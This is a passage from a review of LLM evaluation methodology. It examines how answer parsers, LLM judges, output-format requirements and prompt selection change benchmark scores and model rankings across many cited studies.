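Individual models' accuracy also varied much less across templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under conventional scoring. Under the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Hua and colleagues also report a 17-point range for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.

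They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of the scoring. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, though, their conventional method compared the likelihoods of the answer options instead of parsing text. The experiment therefore compared the models' written answers with the options to which the models assigned the highest probability, rather than rescoring the same outputs.

The templates may have made likelihoods look particularly bad. Five of the 12 included an instruction to write something like "I have chosen option" before the label. A model that follows this instruction is unlikely to produce the label as its next token, so comparing labels at that point may be a poor guide to its choice. Molfese and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared scoring methods with human readings of 1,000 responses. They measured agreement beyond chance using Cohen's kappa,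 scaled so that 100 is perfect. With no required format, likelihoods scored 74.7 and fixed text patterns 90.7. When the prompt required a format, the figures were 94.1 and 97.9.

The one clear test of a text parser in *Flaw or Artifact?* showed almost no problem. On MATH, the average rank correlation was 0.959 with a parser that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and 0.965 with the judge, so a careful parser may be enough there. But the MATH prompts also included worked examples, which show a model how to write its answer, and the wording around them varied very little (from "Problem" to "Task", for example). The outputs may therefore have been easy to parse.

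Even with the judge, the order of models with similar ability still depended on the template. On GPQA, the rank correlation for the four open models rose only to 0.50. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because they were clearly better than the open ones.

The human labels show that individual answers changed as well. Three students marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. For 52% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, and for the other 48%, correctness varied with the template. On ARC-Challenge, correctness stayed the same for 86% of questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect, but on hard questions the effect on single answers is large. The average can stay steady because about as many answers become right as become wrong.

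This matters for prompt engineering, which has to produce more changes in one direction than the other. The 12 templates were paraphrases that differed mainly in layout and wording, and none gave advice about the task. A steady average across them doesn't show that useful instructions would have no effect, or that they would affect every model equally.

A later paper, *The Format Tax*, found that asking for a particular format, such as JSON, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 even when an LLM judge scored the answers. This is compatible with the steady MATH scores here, because asking for JSON is a bigger change than replacing "Problem" with "Task". Together, the two studies suggest that better scoring removes much of the effect of superficial wording changes but not the effect of every instruction.

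### How much accuracy unread answers can hide

Sometimes nobody has a better parser, or the outputs are no longer available. The score and the parse failure rate still limit what the accuracy can be. As before, let *s* be the score with parse failures counted as wrong, and let *u* be the parse failure rate. If every unread answer was wrong, the accuracy is *s*. If every one was right, it is *s* + *u*. So

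*s* ≤ accuracy ≤ *s* + *u*.

Before a prompt change, a share *s* of the outputs is scored correct and a share *u* can't be parsed. After the change, these shares are *s*′ and *u*′. The gain in the share of correct answers lies between *s*′ − (*s* + *u*) and (*s*′ + *u*′) − *s*. When that range includes zero, the scores can't show whether the answers improved.

Results from Molfese and colleagues show how useful the bound can be. They tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,700 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, using four kinds of prompt. They scored the outputs with fixed text patterns and with xFinder, the answer-extracting language model from the first section. The table gives averages over the eight models:

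| Prompt | Text patterns (*s*) | Unread (*u*) | Upper bound | xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No required format | 57.8 | 5.5 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| Reason step by step | 57.6 | 8.2 | 65.8 | 60.3 |
| Required format | 57.7 | 0.6 | 58.3 | 58.0 |
| Five examples | 60.3 | 0.8 | 61.1 | 60.7 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning was no better than requiring a format when the outputs were scored with the text patterns, but 2.3 points better when they were scored with xFinder. Under the bound, the effect could be anything from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 8.1. A researcher choosing between these prompts could therefore reach a different conclusion by changing the parser. The advantage of reasoning was larger on science and mathematics questions, at 3.6 points with xFinder and 1.3 with the text patterns.

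The bound is informative here because few outputs were unreadable, but it becomes uninformative when almost all of them are. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Gemma 4 had to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The parser could read only two of its 1,000 outputs, both of them correct. The benchmark excluded unreadable outputs and reported 100% accuracy. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%, so the score shows only that Gemma's accuracy lies somewhere between 0.2% and 100%.

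Researchers can narrow the range by checking a random sample of the unread outputs. If a share *p* of them is correct, the accuracy is *s* + *u* × *p*. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) found that this share can vary a lot between models. The study ran 36 models on 15 tasks and prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. It compared the parser's scores with labels from a large LLM judge, which matched human annotators' labels 97.5% of the time.

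On mathematics questions, more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's outputs were unreadable to the parser, which lowered the model's score by 29.0 points. Nearly half of the unread answers must have been right. About 20% of Qwen3 32B's outputs were unreadable, but this lowered its score by only 2.6 points, so most of those answers were wrong or missing. A prompt that made every output readable without changing any answers would raise Llama's score far more than Qwen's.

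### Answers that the parser finds and still marks wrong

The bound assumes that the parser scores every answer it finds correctly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that this was often false. The parser might extract a correct answer and then fail to match it with the reference, for example because the model had added extra words. The table separates the accuracy lost this way from the accuracy lost to parse failures:

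| Model and task | Total points lost | From parse failures | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, mathematics | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 23.3 | 0.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

On multiple choice, Qwen3 32B had almost no parse failures but lost 23.8 points, and its rank among the 36 models fell by an average of about 18 places. Gemma 3 27B lost nothing on the same tasks. A prompt that made Qwen write only the letter could therefore produce a large gain that wouldn't transfer to Gemma, even though the parser could already read nearly all of Qwen's outputs. On mathematics, the same kind of prompt would probably help Llama 3 70B the most. Both predictions are inferences from the scoring errors, since the researchers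 didn't try other prompts to repair them.

A lenient fallback achieves less if it is used only when the first parser finds no answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model to judge answers. On multiple-choice tasks, it agreed with the reference labels 97.7% of the time when it scored every output, compared with 88.8% for the parser alone. When they used the model only for parse failures, agreement was 90.5%, because most of the parser's errors were in outputs from which it had extracted an answer.

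A lenient fallback can also favour models that ignore the format. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes how this happened on its public ranking until October 2026. If a model put its answer in a box, as instructed, the scoring program read only the box. Otherwise, the program looked for a letter at the start of the response or, failing that, any option letter in the text. Models that boxed fewer answers therefore had more chances of a lucky match. A model that used a box on 95% of exam questions ranked two places below one that used it on 6% and six places below one that used it on 32%.

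Lyu found a similar problem with a parser that inferred answers from loose patterns. For one pair of models on MMLU, it extracted answers from 80.4% of the original model's outputs and 99.8% of the trained model's. The measured gain from training was 14.2 points with this parser, but 3.8 with the parser that required a clearly stated answer. A second parser should accept answers in varied forms without supplying answers that the model didn't give.

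Some parsers take the wrong answer from a response that contains several. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes a method in which a model sees several candidate solutions before giving its own. A response might mention that a candidate's answer was 50, check it, and finish with 42. A parser that takes the first valid answer returns 50. If *w* is the share of outputs misread in ways like this, the bounds widen to *s* − *w* and *s* + *u* + *w*.

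### A parser correction that is hard to trust

Dwivedi and Soni report one of the largest changes from rescoring. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to sort 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over the categories.

| Examples in prompt | Parse failures, first parser | F1, first parser | F1, second parser |
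|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

Adding five examples seems to ruin the model's performance when the outputs are scored with the first parser, but F1 falls by only 0.12 with the second. If the results are right, formatting explains most of the fall measured with the first parser, and the examples still make the answers somewhat worse.

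Dwivedi and Soni's explanation for the parse failures doesn't match their published code. They say the first parser failed on an output ending "I would classify this as: World" because a colon and other characters came before the label. But the printed code for that parser searches for each label anywhere in the text, ignoring case, so it would have found "World". The full output they quote also appears to exceed their 20-token limit.

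The printed parser would miss a variant such as "Sci/Tech" for "Science/Technology". But only 51 of the 200 articles belonged to that category, so such misses are unlikely to explain a failure rate of 76%. Either the researchers ran code that differed from what they printed, or something else caused the failures.

The results from the second parser are uncertain too. It takes the first category name it finds, so a response that mentions business before answering World would count as Business. Such errors could cause some of the remaining fall in F1, which the researchers attribute to worse classification. Their table is reasonable evidence that the choice of parser mattered, but without the raw outputs it is weak evidence of how much the examples harmed the answers.

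### Answers that the model never reached

Rescoring can't recover an answer if the model ran out of tokens before writing it, so researchers have to run the model again with a higher token limit. When Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this on GSM8K in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, the apparent effect of training reversed.

One study fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models (trained them further on example answers) and compared them with the originals. With a limit of 192 tokens, the original 9-billion-parameter model scored 1.0% and the tuned version 14.0%, an apparent gain of 13 points. With 768 tokens, the original scored 24.0% and the tuned version 14.5%, a loss of 9.5 points. The higher limit hardly affected the tuned model because its answers were brief, but the original had been reaching the lower limit while it was still reasoning.

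The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose even more, from 19.5% to 78.0%, while its tuned version scored 19.5% with the higher limit. Oddly, the larger original model reached only 24.0%. It may still have been running out of tokens, or failing to give a readable answer for some other reason. If so, the real loss from tuning it was greater than 9.5 points.

As in Lyu's study, the outputs changed because of training rather than a prompt, but a prompt to answer briefly could produce the same illusion. Under a tight limit, it would help a model that writes long solutions and do nothing for one that already stops early. With a higher limit, the same prompt might lower the first model's score by cutting out useful reasoning.

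The bound still applies, but only to the model's accuracy under that token limit, not to what it would have scored with a higher one.

### When the LLM judge makes the mistakes

An LLM judge avoids many of the problems of fixed patterns, but its verdict must also be parsed, and that can fail too. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used eight models to judge computer-written code comments in five languages. The judges had to return JSON, but some produced malformed JSON, repeated themselves until they reached the token limit, or refused to answer. The smallest judge, gpt-oss-20b, failed on more than 20% of prompts.

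Other failures were harder to notice. When Qwen3-VL-235B, acting as the judge, had to explain its reasoning first, it returned valid JSON with empty fields for more than 60% of cases in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch. An ordinary JSON validity check would pass all of these. If a program then treats an empty verdict as "incorrect", it lowers the tested model's score because of the judge's formatting problem.

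These conditions were unusually demanding, with long prompts, 26 types of error to check and several languages. Formatting was a much smaller problem in *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity. In a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-5.5 returned a valid judgment on 997 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 973. Their valid judgments agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 91% of the time.

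Even when a verdict is readable, a judge can be too strict or too generous. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected, so it scored GPT-4o at 62.1% correct, compared with 72.0% when people did the scoring.

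This kind of error shrinks a real gain. Suppose a judge accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *A*, the measured accuracy is

*tA* + *f*(1 − *A*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*A*.

In the legal example, *t* is 85.0% and *f* is 3.2%, so a true improvement of 10 points would appear as about 8.2. If *t* and *f* are the same for both prompts, the better prompt still scores higher.

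They may not be the same, though. In the legal study, the judge sometimes rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. A prompt that asks for fuller answers could therefore raise *t*, and with it the score, without making the model right more often. This kind of format gain comes from the judge, and it would be harder to detect than a missing box.

Judges that only extract an answer can accept invalid responses. Molfese and colleagues found that xFinder agreed with people better than text patterns did when the prompt left the format open, but it often chose an option when people thought the response had no valid answer. They built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option and whose conclusion gave another. The larger version of xFinder marked only 1.9% of these as invalid, and 10.9% of 1,000 responses that argued for several options.

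Sometimes xFinder seemed to answer the question itself. The researchers gave it ambiguous responses that did not commit to any option, so it was a mistake for xFinder to choose one. With one kind of ambiguous response, the larger version rarely chose an option, but when it did, up to 89.9% of its choices were the correct answer to the question. A judge that does this gives the tested model credit for the judge's knowledge. This would tend to raise the scores of vague responses the most, which could hide the improvement from a prompt that gets a model to commit to an answer.

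Giving the judge a reference answer helps, but it can introduce other errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while those that rely only on references reject correct answers that the references omit. Larger judges were also more accurate in the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, where Qwen3 14B agreed with the reference labels on 99.1% of ARC-Challenge answers and an untuned Qwen3 0.6B on 50.2%. Accuracy improved little above about 10 billion parameters, and asking the judge to reason first didn't help. Because those labels also came from an LLM, the test could miss mistakes that large judges share.

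The wording of a judge's own prompt can also change its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two prompts with the same meaning to ask GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two responses was better. Each judge compared the responses to each of ten questions 20 times per prompt. Changing the wording changed the usual winner on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, and choosing the better response is less clear-cut than checking an answer against a reference. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, where the judge had a reference, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed the four open models' average ARC-Challenge scores by less than 0.2 points.

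## Whether following the output format counts as part of a model's ability

Better scoring can show how many points a model lost because a program couldn't read its answers. But whether the model should have lost those points depends on what the score is for, and researchers disagree about it.

Cersosimo (2026) writes in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* that "formatting is not separable from correctness" when software passes a model's answer straight to another program, because that program may be unable to read an answer that a person could. The study therefore scored an answer 1 if its content was correct and its format was valid, and 0 otherwise. It tested nine small models on 1,085 multiple-choice questions, each with an instruction to reply with one letter and nothing else.

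Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *Measuring what Matters* that a benchmark should measure only the ability it claims to measure. If a chemistry test takes off points for a code fence that one line of code could remove, its score partly measures formatting rather than chemistry. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON for at least some questions. They recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

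Cersosimo's results show that a model can follow the format without knowing the answers. OLMo2 1B followed the format 99.3% of the time, but only 34.2% of its answers were right. Random guessing would score about 33%, given the mix of two-, three- and four-option questions. Larger models show a milder version of this. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the median model produced JSON with the required structure 97.5% of the time. Even models above 97% got between 17% and 31% of the individual values wrong.

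The strict rule made little difference to the top of Cersosimo's ranking, because the three best models never broke the format. Zephyr 3B broke it in 10.3% of its answers and came fifth, with 54.2%. Even if all of those answers had been counted as right, it would have scored 64.5%, just below the fourth model's 64.6%. The choice of rule matters much more when a model breaks the format often.

### Nine models and one schema

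Pydantic is a Python library for checking data. A programmer writes a schema, which lists the fields a program expects and the limits on each, and Pydantic reports an error if the data doesn't match. Verma tested how well nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic could fill such schemas. The failed responses described in the first section come from this study.

Each run took one question through three steps. In the "identify" step, the model listed the people, places and other things in the question and gave each an identifier. In "gather", it wrote down facts about them, with a short note on what the facts covered. In "answer", it answered the question and stated its confidence. An identifier had to be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a lowercase letter, and contain only lowercase letters, digits and underscores. The note could have at most 250 characters and the answer at most 400.

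The prompt included the schema and an instruction to return only JSON, without a code fence. If an output failed the check, the model received the error message and could retry up to three times.

The table shows the percentage of steps at which each model gave a valid output, under three scoring rules. The last column gives the most common type of failure and its share of the model's failed attempts.

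| Model | First attempt, strict | First attempt, fence removed | Within four attempts, strict | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 54.9 | 94.9 | Code fence (72.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 100 | Code fence (61.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 81.0 | 100 | Schema copied back (72.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 100 | Text too long (64.3%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1 | 88.1 | 99.5 | Invalid identifier (66.7%) |
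| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.4 | 94.4 | 100 | Invalid identifier (85.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 100 | Text too long (76.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.7 | 95.7 | 100 | Invalid identifier (72.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3 | 96.3 | 100 | Invalid identifier (88.9%) |

Of the 3,997 attempts, including some with looser versions of the schema, 1,126 failed. Code fences accounted for 60.5% of the failures, overlong text for 23.4% and invalid identifiers for 11.2%. But Haiku produced 878 of the failures, so these figures mostly reflect how Haiku failed.

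The scoring rule can change which model looks better. All nine models answered the same 50 HotpotQA questions, and 21.6% of Sonnet 5's attempts failed the strict check, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Sonnet 4.6. With code fences removed, Sonnet 5's failure rate falls to 5.5%, while the other two rates don't change. Newer models don't always format better. Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, but its successor, Sonnet 5, regularly did.

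Verma checked only whether the outputs matched the schema, so a model could pass every check in this study and still answer every question incorrectly.

### Three verdicts on Claude Haiku 4.5

Haiku put a code fence around every one of its 475 first attempts, despite the instruction not to. Here are its results at each step:

| Step | Times reached | Valid at once | Valid with fence removed | Valid within four attempts |
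|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 166 | 0 | 144 | 166 |
| Gather | 166 | 0 | 21 | 143 |
| Answer | 143 | 0 | 96 | 142 |
| Total | 475 | 0 | 261 | 451 |

Under the strict rule, Haiku can't do the task at all. With code fences removed, it is good at the first step and poor at the second. With retries, it succeeds at 95% of steps and completes 142 of 166 runs. The outputs are the same in all three cases, and which verdict is correct depends on how a developer uses the model. A developer whose program makes a single call and doesn't clean up the reply would get nothing usable from Haiku, while one who allows retries would get a working system most of the time.

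Retries take extra time and compute, though. Haiku needed 9.4 attempts per completed run, while Opus 4.8 needed 3.2, close to the minimum of three. A score that allows retries hides this difference unless the number of attempts is listed with it.

Removing the fence also helps less here than it did with Gemma's arithmetic answers. At the gather step, 145 of Haiku's 166 first attempts still failed with the fence removed. In all 24 steps that Haiku never got right, the last attempt had a field that was too long, and the same field had been too long since the first attempt. The error message for a fenced output mentions only invalid JSON, so in 23 of the 24 cases Haiku got only one message about length before its last attempt. The limit was in the prompt, but Haiku would have been alerted to the problem sooner if the program had removed the fence before writing the error message. Verma suggests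 this change but didn't test it.

These hidden failures can also make a prompt look harmful when it isn't. Verma tried a prompt that showed Haiku an example of a fenced reply and told it not to write one. Fences appeared in 25.0% of attempts, down from 49.0%, while the share that failed because of length rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. It looks as if the prompt made Haiku write longer text. But when Verma also counted the length violations inside fences, the figures were 37.8% before and 36.9% after. The new prompt had probably just exposed violations that were already there. (The two sets of runs didn't use the same mix of questions, so they can't show how well the prompt worked.)

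It's also debatable whether every limit in the schema should have counted. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. Verma checked the same outputs against a schema with higher limits, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A note of 251 characters is a failure if a database really has room for only 250, but if the programmer just picked a round number, the score reflects that choice as much as Sonnet's ability.

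### Separating format from meaning

*PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) gives each model two scores instead of choosing between rules. Six open models with up to 9 billion parameters read descriptions of photographs and returned six details, such as the camera and the lens, as JSON. The Raw Output Score requires valid JSON with exactly the right keys and value types. For the Canonical Semantic Score, a program first removes code fences and surrounding text, fixes small errors such as stray commas, and standardises keys and units. Both are F1 scores on 37,346 test examples.

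| Model | Raw Output Score | Gain from repair | Canonical Semantic Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 0.685 | +0.060 | 0.745 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.522 | +0.134 | 0.656 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.421 | +0.167 | 0.588 |
| Phi-3 | 0.284 | +0.114 | 0.398 |
| StableLM | 0.168 | +0.144 | 0.312 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.116 | +0.130 | 0.246 |

Most of the difference between the models in the table is in what they extracted. This doesn't support Kotte's conclusion that such systems fail because of unreliable formatting and not because the models lack understanding. Repairing the format helped every model, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank only from 0.569 to 0.499, and the order stayed the same. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap grew after the repair, from 0.415 to 0.460. The models are small and fairly old, and they were tested on a single task, so the balance could be different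 for other models or tasks.

The study also shows how repairing a model's output can go beyond fixing the format and change the answers. Kotte trained a small model to judge which of the six models' values was most likely to be right for each detail, and used it to replace doubtful values. This raised the best score from 0.745 to 0.890. The combined system may be useful in a product, but its score doesn't measure how well Gemma-9B formats its answers.

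### Reasoning first, format afterwards

If software can guarantee a readable answer, a developer may not need the model to follow the format. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this without the loss of accuracy that often comes from making a model reason inside a required format. In their method, In-Writing, the model writes freely until it produces the token that normally ends its reply. The software then switches on constrained decoding, and the same model adds its final answer in a short JSON object, using about 5 to 20 extra tokens.

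They compared it with looking for the words "answer is" in the plain text and with constraining the whole reply. On GSM8K, with nine versions of the prompt and no worked examples, average results were as follows:

| Model | Plain text, readable | Plain text, accuracy | Fully constrained, accuracy | In-Writing, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47 | 34.8 | 66.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 62.7 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
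| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62 | 46.5 | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 | 89.9 | 85.7 | 93.4 |

With In-Writing, every output was readable. The models' reasoning was the same as in the plain-text version, so the gains come entirely from the last step. Qwen3-8B, which already followed the format, gained almost nothing, while Qwen3-1.7B more than doubled its score. The gap between their scores fell from 57 points to 16.

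The effect on prompt sensitivity was also large. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across the nine prompts fell from 34.7 points to 0.4, so nearly all of the apparent difference between good and bad prompts for this model came from whether the parser could read the answer. When the model had to join the last letters of several words, the standard deviation fell only from 26.2 points to 7.1, so on that task the prompts also affected the reasoning or the final step.

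In-Writing depends on switching at the right moment. An earlier version also switched whenever the model wrote an opening brace, which can happen in the middle of a calculation. This cut the reasoning short and lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 93.4% to 61.9%.

A readable answer may also differ from the one the model reached. In one case, the text ended with $52,500 but the JSON contained 52. Both were wrong, so the mistake didn't affect the score. Converting the answer to JSON can also improve it. On a puzzle about dance partners, a model concluded that Bob was dancing with Helga but didn't give the option's letter, and the JSON then supplied the correct one, A. It seems fair to credit the model for this, since the same model made the conversion. It would be less fair if a larger model had done it, and Nguyen and colleagues found that separate parser models sometimes corrected answers as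 well as extracting them.

Compliance still matters because this approach requires control over which tokens the model may produce. Developers who use a model through a company's API often have only the provider's structured-output mode, if it offers one. Verma notes that these modes differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, and that some rules, such as requiring two fields to agree, still need a check afterwards.

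### When a format failure should count

If the prompt didn't state the required format, a parsing failure shows only that the model's usual format differs from the one the parser accepts. *The IOL-AI Challenge* tested models on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, many of which need a list of answers. On an older set of puzzles, the prompts didn't specify a format for these lists, and cleaning up the answers added 24.3 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 24.8 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 2026 puzzles, the prompt asked for a JSON list or one answer per line, and the clean-up added 14.1, 6.8 and 0 points for the same models. Stating the format probably prevented some of the failures, but the researchers had developed their clean-up program on the older puzzles, so it may have suited those better.

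A stated rule can still leave it unclear what to write. When an address began with a number, a GPT-5.6 model gave Verma's program the identifier `888_7th_avenue`. The schema prohibited identifiers that start with a digit but didn't specify what to use instead.

Whether a failure should count also depends on whether a program could repair it without knowing anything about the subject. A program can remove a code fence or rename a key, but it can't shorten a note without deciding what to leave out, or supply an answer that the model never reached. Failures that a program can't repair should usually count even in a test of knowledge or reasoning, unless they result from an arbitrary limit.

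Whether a formatting error counts as a failure also depends on the intended use. Someone testing whether a model could help with something dangerous should repair every formatting error, because a determined user would. In an automated system with no repair step, the same error is a failure.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used a rule between these extremes. Models played chess by issuing commands, and lost the game if they failed three times in a row to give a valid one. The researchers wanted to imitate systems in which a model must follow basic instructions before it can solve anything. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of games through such errors or by taking too many turns without moving, and only 2.8% by checkmate. For reasoning models, the figures were 24.4% and zero.

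Qwen2.5-Max ranked first among the models without reasoning training, although it won no games. It did so by making no instruction errors and drawing 96.7% of its games. The ranking of these models therefore mostly reflects compliance, which is useful for choosing a model to run unattended but measures little about chess ability. Kolasani and colleagues report the reasons for losses separately, so readers can distinguish compliance from chess ability.

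The best argument for strict scoring is that repairing outputs removes the advantage a model gained by following instructions. On the 2026 linguistics puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 49.6 before clean-up. Afterwards, GPT still had 52.2 because its output needed no repairs, and Gemini had 56.4. A developer who doesn't plan to write a clean-up program would have good reason to prefer the first ranking. Such programs also fix only the errors their writers anticipated, so a lenient score can favour models whose mistakes are already familiar.

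The best argument against counting format is that a strict score mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to follow the format, and the reader can't separate them afterwards. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B before further training, and the model scored 0 out of 200 tasks. For 167 of them, the scoring program looked for a final line beginning with "ANSWER:", which the model didn't write consistently. Spot checks found correct reasoning and correct answers. Training could therefore have raised the score just by teaching the model to write that line, so the researchers had a language model read the answers instead. The missing line may not fully explain the zero score, however, because the model also failed the other 33 tasks.

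## Whether to compare models on one prompt, many prompts or each model's best

Even if everyone agreed on how to treat formatting errors, the choice of prompts could still determine which model comes first. On the chess puzzles, tuning each model's prompt moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from third place to first. There are four common comparison designs, described below in terms of *S*(*m*, *p*), the score of model *m* with prompt *p*.

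- One shared prompt: every model gets the same *p*, and the evaluator compares *S*(*m*, *p*).
- An average over shared prompts: every model gets the same *k* prompts, and the evaluator compares (*S*(*m*, *p*₁) + … + *S*(*m*, *p*ₖ)) / *k*.
- A tuned prompt: a search with the same budget for every model finds a prompt *p*ₘ on training questions, and the evaluator compares *S*(*m*, *p*ₘ) on new questions.
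- The developer's own setup: each company chooses the prompt, and often the software around the model as well.

| Design | What it estimates | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | Results for someone who sends exactly this text | One run per model | Favours models whose habits suit the prompt and parser |
| Average over shared prompts | Results for someone who writes a reasonable prompt without testing it | *k* runs per model | Depends on who wrote the prompts |
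| Tuned prompt, equal budget | Results for someone willing to search for a good prompt | Many trial runs, plus training questions | Can overfit, and favours models that suit the optimiser |
| Developer's own setup | The best result the developer can get | Mostly falls on the developer | Rewards effort and money as well as the model |

The right design depends on what the reader wants to know. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) tests how well models recommend what a learner should study next, using prompts that supply different amounts of information. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model in one condition, while three other models made no mistakes in another. A tutoring service that can tell the model how topics depend on each other should compare models tested with that information, because an average over all the conditions wouldn't describe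 any real service.

### Identical wording and unequal treatment

A single shared prompt takes little work, is easy to repeat, and stops an evaluator from writing a better prompt for a favourite model. But it treats models equally only if the prompt and the parser suit them equally well. If the parser reads only `\boxed{}` and the prompt doesn't mention boxes, the evaluator has in effect tuned the test for models that learned to box their answers in training. Similarly, Gemma 2 9B's use of code fences gave Qwen 2.5 7B a 74-point lead, which disappeared once each model had its own prompt.

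Stating the format and using a better parser removes much of this problem. A neutral prompt, one that favours no model, would be simpler still, but it may not exist. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, compared models on a test with no task. A program gave each model two random tokens, added the model's most probable next token, and repeated this with the latest two tokens each time. Vera Zúñiga counted the runs, out of 96, that ended with one token repeating forever, then put the same nine tokens from a table of contents in front of the text at every step.

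The nine tokens raised the share of repeating runs from 21% to 98% for Falcon3-1B and lowered it from 56% to zero for SmolLM-1.7B. The share rose for two of the six models and fell for four. There was no answer to parse and no instruction to follow, so formatting failures can't explain the difference. The effect provides little direct evidence about benchmark scores, though, because four of the six models produced no repeating runs when given their last 16 tokens as context.

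Evidence from ordinary benchmarks supports the same conclusion. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which layout changes that didn't alter the meaning moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. Vera Zúñiga also cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which the order of the worked examples in a prompt mattered a great deal, but the best orders for a 2.7-billion-parameter model had almost nothing in common with the best for a 175-billion-parameter model (the correlation was 0.05).

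### Averaging over many prompts

If no wording is neutral, evaluators can test each model on many prompts and average the scores. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argued for this in *State of What Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation* (2024), and later work on the subject usually starts from that paper. If a model's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ, the average over *k* randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of σ/√*k*. With σ at 6 points and nine prompts, the standard error due to wording is 2 points. Evaluators also learn how much the score varies between prompts, which they can't learn from a single prompt.

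A study of embedding models shows most clearly how much testing with a single prompt can hide. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and search engines use them to find relevant documents. Many of them accept a short instruction with the text. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six such models on 11 English datasets with about 40 instructions for each. Three language models wrote the instructions, which averaged about eight words, and the researchers checked that they made sense.

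For the typical combination of model and dataset, the standard deviation across prompts was between 2% and 6% of the average score. For a few combinations involving the BGE family of models it was 30% to 45%. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then built leaderboards from these results, combining each model's ranks on the 11 datasets into one order:

| Prompts used | Result |
|---|---|
| Default prompt for every model | KaLM and Qwen3 first and second, e5-large third, the three BGE models last |
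| Best prompt for one model, default for the rest | bge-large rises from fifth to third |
| Best prompt for one model, worst for the rest | Any of the six can come first, including bge-small, which was last |

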